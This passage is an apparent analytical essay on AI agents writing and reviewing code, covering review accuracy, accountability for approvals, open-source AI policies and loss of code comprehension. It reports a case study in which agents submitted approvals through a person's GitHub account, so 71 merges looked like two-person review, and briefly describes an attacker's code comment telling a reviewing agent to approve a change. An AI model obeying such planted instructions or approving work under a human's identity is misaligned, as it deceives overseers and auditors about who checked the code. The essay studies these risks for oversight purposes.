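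Most tasks start with much less. The request "Make the import skip duplicates" doesn't specify what counts as a duplicate, what should happen to the old ones, or whether two people may import at once. Tests can enforce the answers, but someone has to think of the questions first, and people often think of them only when they see a proposed solution. At least 19 regressions got past even Bun's unusually large test suite.

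Monperrus keeps human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The customer import is such a change, but nothing marks it as one. A classifier that reads the repository would label it an ordinary bug fix, and the agent can't flag a requirement it wasn't given. The exception is reasonable, but applying it requires someone who already suspects that the task leaves out a requirement.

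### Whether agents inspect better

An agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of every changed function at any time of day, without getting tired. This is the best reason to use one as a reviewer, even if people continue to read the code. Monperrus also cites SWE-bench, where agents went from solving about 2% of programming tasks to more than 70% in roughly two years.

Solving tasks is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's solution, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed a task-solving benchmark's tests. Direct evidence on review is less favourable to agents. *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (2025) tested eight models on 67,910 examples and found that they "still exhibit great limitations". Models have improved since, but GitHub estimates that the most thorough version of its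 AI reviewer still misses about a third of issues. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the same issues a careful person would catch in the same pull requests, so the claim that agents review better than people is unproven.

Monperrus calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but GitHub's take several minutes, and separate runs of one model can find different bugs. Repeating a review may therefore find bugs the first run missed, and a single clean run is less conclusive than it would be if reviews were deterministic.

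He responds to several objections himself. To reduce missed defects, he would require independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change can merge. This is safer than voting on individual findings, because one agent's objection would block the change instead of being outvoted. But the agents can all make the same mistake, and one false alarm would hold up a good change. To catch security problems that the agents might all miss, he recommends specialised reviewers.

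Monperrus acknowledges that no known defence fully solves the problem of hidden instructions. An attacker could use a code comment to tell the reviewing agent to approve the change. A human reader could ignore the instruction and would probably become suspicious.

### Who understands the code afterwards

Reading code also teaches people how the program works. Monperrus would replace this with explanations that agents write on request, but these can be wrong, like any other summary of the code. They also may not be enough, since the developers in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood their code less well after agents had helped them write it.

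The Claude Code team has given up some of this understanding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, and describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to an earlier O'Reilly account, Anthropic still expected its engineers to understand every line an agent wrote, "for now", to prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents.

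Few people ever understood all of a large program, so losing that complete understanding may not matter much. It would be more serious if nobody understood the part that had just failed. An agent could still investigate, but the people in charge would have to trust its explanation when a mistake would do the most harm. Revert rates over a few months can't show how often this will happen.

### Reviewing intent and design

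Thoughtworks takes a middle position. It accepts that line-by-line reading can't keep up when an agent writes 500 lines in five seconds and a person needs half an hour to review them. It proposes that people decide what the software is for, how its parts fit together and which constraints agents must obey. A senior and a junior engineer could work with an agent together, so that the junior learns while they shape the code. Teams would also meet occasionally to read parts of the agent-written code, to understand the system rather than find bugs.

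For the customer import, ten minutes of this before the session could help more than an hour reading the diff. Someone would ask what counts as a duplicate and probably suggest a uniqueness rule, which would settle both the shared addresses and the race condition. Monperrus leaves people a similar role, since he wants them to settle architecture in design documents and ethical questions in the requirements. He would also rely on monitoring after release, but that might not reveal customers the import had silently skipped.

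But a design can change after people have approved it. People who had reviewed only a plan for the customer import would believe that the uniqueness rule was in place. To review the design as built, they would also have to learn that the agent had dropped the rule, the most important design decision in the change.

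## Who answers for an approval

Suppose the customer import merges, and a month later a business customer complains that two of its employees never appeared in the database. Someone looks up who approved the change. GitHub's record of an approval shows an account, a revision, a verdict and a time. People usually infer from this that the account's owner read the change, chose to accept it and will help fix it. When agents do some of the work, each of those inferences can be wrong.

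| Question | A possible answer for the customer import | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account acted? | The reviewer's | The approval record |
| Who examined the change? | An AI reviewer read the diff, and the reviewer skimmed its comments | The reviewer's notes, if there are any |
| Who decided to accept it? | The operator, who told the reviewer it was urgent | Perhaps a chat message |
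| Who will maintain it? | A developer who was on holiday that week | The team's list of code owners |

### Why auditors look for a second person

Separation of duties means nobody approves their own change. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes. A programmer who can merge alone could add a line that sends refunds to his own bank account. If a colleague has to approve the change, the programmer needs one who is careless or willing to help.

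An auditor who arrives months later can't watch the reviews and has no time to reread thousands of changes, but can check a sample to confirm that a second account approved each change before it merged. This is good evidence as long as each account represents one person.

SOC 2 is an audit of how a company protects its clients' data. According to Manji, its criterion for software changes is that a company authorises, tests, approves and implements them in a controlled way. It doesn't require a second person, so approval from another account is the evidence his company chose to offer. The draft rules of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, are stricter and would require two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch.

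### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. While preparing for a SOC 2 audit, he found that the company's records satisfied its approval rule but didn't show whether a person or an agent had made each decision.

He studied the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and associated 657 of them (83.6%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as an agent's name in a commit. He inferred that the other 428 were associated with agents because they came from his own account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests. He could check the session records for 342 of those 428, and he found the agent's command in the records for 330.

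The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and ran the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agents used his account, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts. Manji's account could approve and merge changes and alter the approval rules.

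From 3 October, the company consistently enforced a rule that every change to the main version needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, 263 pull requests had merged under this rule, not counting automatic updates by a bot.

| Account behind the only valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
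| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with markers of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such markers | 14 |

Of the 263 merges, 71 (27%) had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub's record shows one colleague checking another's work, although agents may have both written and checked the code. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, the version of the product that clients use. Manji expects an auditor to read those approvals as his own.

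### Recomputing the rule

Manji didn't take GitHub's enforcement on trust. He recomputed the rule for every merged pull request from the stored records:

1. Take the last revision before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision by an account other than the author's. The approval must predate the merge, and the reviewer must not have replaced it with a later verdict.
3. Find the latest run of the required test that started on that revision before the merge. It must also have finished before the merge, and passed.

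The customer import could fail this check even if its page showed an approval and a green mark:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tests pass on the first revision |
| 10:05 | A colleague approves that revision |
| 10:20 | The agent pushes a clearer error message, which creates a second revision |
| 10:21 | Someone merges the second revision |
| 10:26 | The tests pass on the second revision |

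The approval was for the first revision, and the tests on the second finished five minutes too late. GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when the code changes. At Bashi AI, it cancelled approvals on a quarter of the pull requests merged from 28 September, and a reviewer then had to approve nearly all of them again.

All 263 merges passed Manji's check. Before 28 September, when administrators could still merge without approval, only 103 of 391 had passed. Most of the rest failed because nobody else had approved the change in time. From 28 September, 24 merges failed, some because enforcement was temporarily off, some because a script had misread the test results, and some because the changes went into side branches that the rule didn't cover.

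The check needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it regularly. It helps find merges without the required evidence. But all 71 agent-submitted approvals passed, because the check compares accounts without identifying who was using them.

### What the session records could settle

From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and he matched every approval to an agent's command in the session records. Many of these commands ran a script that approved a change only if all its checks had passed on that exact revision. He examined 15 of the matches by hand, and all were correct.

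A command shows that an agent submitted an approval, but not who made the decision. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and told a session to pass them on. He had left others to sessions with instructions to review the change critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out how many of the 71 approvals were his own decisions, and the number may be anywhere from none to all of them.

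The records also covered only part of the work, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days and Manji had only those on his own computer. The earliest were from 14 September. He therefore couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals, and some of the 192 merges that relied on an engineer's approval may not have been reviewed by a person.

### What the engineers meant by approving

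A short survey of the two engineers covers some of what the records leave out. One said that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings, reads the exact text to be posted and decides whether to approve. The survey also asked whether they had read and understood every changed line. This engineer answered 3 on a five-point scale and the other answered 4.

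Neither could reliably tell whether a colleague or a colleague's agent had prepared a pull request. They rated their knowledge of this 2 and 3 out of 5.

Their workload makes it unlikely that they read everything closely:

259 approvals ÷ 28 days of reviewing ≈ 9 approvals per engineer per day

Nine reviews at an hour each would take more than a working day, and both engineers also wrote code. The average review didn't need an hour, because some approvals were for a bot's routine updates and others repeated an earlier approval after a trivial change. Still, an approval here usually meant that a person had weighed the agents' findings and accepted the change, so the person could easily miss a fault that the agents had missed.

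Some approvals were conditional. One engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it treated both as full approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who wrote "Approved, provided no two customers share an address" on the customer import would also have allowed it to merge. Requesting changes until somebody had confirmed the condition would be safer.

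Manji studied his own company, which limits what others can conclude from his account. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers who answered his questions. He wrote the paper with Claude's help, and the underlying records are private and unaudited. But the main counts come from GitHub's records rather than his memory, and many of them are unflattering to him, which I wouldn't expect in a vendor's success story. The case is convincing evidence that a team can satisfy a two-person rule without knowing whether two people took part, though it doesn't show how many other teams do.

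Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the approval rules. The list is essential because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. He hadn't tested any of this, and his agents were still using his account three days after the study ended. With these changes, an approval would be good evidence that a person had made the decision, but still poor evidence that they had examined the change, since anyone can approve a diff without opening it.

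### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects receive changes from strangers, so some have written down who must answer for AI-written code. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most-starred GitHub repositories for AI policies and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% allow AI help, 51% require contributors to disclose it, and 74% require a person to be involved, typically by reviewing and understanding the code.

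The disclosure figure may be slightly high because Hora and Robbes count Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, as requiring disclosure, although its policy only encourages it.

A larger follow-up found similar results. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 14.9% forbid it. Two thirds require a high level of human involvement, but only 43.4% explicitly hold the contributor accountable. A project can therefore require a person to review the code without saying who must deal with it when it fails.

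Contributors to the Linux kernel end a commit message with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. According to the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits the change has to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

LLVM, a project that builds compilers and related tools, requires contributors to read and review AI-generated code before asking others to review it. Contributors count as the authors of that code and must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the rule after AI-assisted nuisance contributions increased during 2025.

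These rules mainly concern the person submitting the change. Under the policy of uv, a Python package manager, contributors remain responsible for the code they publish, and maintainers are also responsible for what they merge and release. The same division makes sense for the customer import. The operator should answer for what "duplicate" means and for the claim that all tests pass, and the reviewer should answer for accepting that claim without evidence.

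Maintainers can't observe whether a contributor understands the code. They can ask questions, but the contributor may paste them into an agent and send back its answers. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI tools. This rule depends on the contributor's honesty, unless a maintainer asks for the explanation in a live conversation.

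### Whether a name makes the code safer

A named approver who didn't understand the change doesn't seem to make it any safer. If the reviewer of the customer import approves it without reading it, the race condition reaches customers just as it would have without an approval. The company has someone to blame, and may also have false confidence in the change if others assume the reviewer checked the code.

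Defenders of named responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Some evidence from aviation supports this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which relying too much on automation could lead to mistakes. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors.

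But in the same experiment, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The link with felt accountability came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, cites another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability did improve performance. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with code reviewers.

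Adding a reviewer's name to a pull request is closer to the imposed accountability that made no difference than to the felt accountability that went with more checking. A team that wants reviewers to feel accountable has to give them something to do. Writing the short note suggested earlier, on what they checked, would be enough, especially if it also lists what they didn't check. They should write it during the review rather than from memory afterward, because the pilots often remembered seeing information that had never been there.

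Colleagues may also create some of this sense of responsibility. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described feeling responsible to one another in ordinary review, but mainly to their own standards when the reviewer was an AI. Those standards could be enough for a conscientious engineer, but the finding suggests that replacing a colleague with an AI reviewer removes some social pressure as well as a second human reviewer.

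Knowing who approved a change has some practical value after a mistake, even if that person was careless. The company knows whom to call and can give that person fewer changes to approve. This may reduce the damage from later mistakes, although it doesn't help the customers affected by the first one. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues also wanted an identifiable owner after the merge. I think the objection holds for a name alone, and the best reply is to tie the name to work that others can see.

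### Understanding after the merge

Whoever maintains the code needs to understand it, even if the person who approved it has left the company. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey calls the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". Developers learn something about how code works by writing it, even badly. They can skip that learning when they accept an agent's code, but they have to catch up when it breaks.

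Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this effect in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program alone and another with an AI chat tool, and read only the description of a third. Participants then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in both programs and in an unfamiliar solution to the third task.

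| Code | Planted faults found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Made with the chat tool | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chat tool saved about ten minutes of programming on average, which outweighs the extra 30 seconds of searching. The missed faults are more worrying. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

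An independent reviewer starts out having never seen the code, and the operator of an unattended agent may not know much more about it. Participants using the chat tool had to fit its output into their programs and test it, whereas an operator can return after three hours to a finished pull request. The study's tasks were tiny, though, and participants searched for faults soon after writing the code. They said they had recognised from memory about 59% of the faults they found in their own code, an advantage that would probably fade before a repair six months later.

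*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents reduced people's understanding of their own code. The 54 participants, all computer science students, built a small web game with either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Because the agent's users could review each diff and read the agent's summary of its work, the result suggests that these materials teach people less than writing the code does. Agent users who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically understood their code less. These habits may not be the cause, since less motivated students may have been more likely to have them.

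Evidence from whole teams is weaker. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. The writers describe code that works and passes its tests, but say that when somebody has to change or explain it, debugging is harder and knowledge of the system is scattered. Teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly put off understanding code for as long as it worked. These accounts are plausible, but Tavantzis and colleagues searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who already saw a problem. The review doesn't estimate how common the problem is. Nobody seems to have measured a team's understanding before and after it began merging agents' code.

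A team doesn't need every member to understand every change. As Tavantzis and colleagues point out, a gap in one person's understanding does little harm if a colleague can fill it when needed. For each important part of the program, the team can name a future maintainer, who explains each change to that part before it merges. Practitioners call this a comprehension gate.

As a test, the future maintainer of the customer import could explain, without the agent's help, what happens when two clerks import the same new customer at once. Tracing the code step by step shows that the table ends up with two records for that customer. Someone who expects only one isn't ready to maintain the import.
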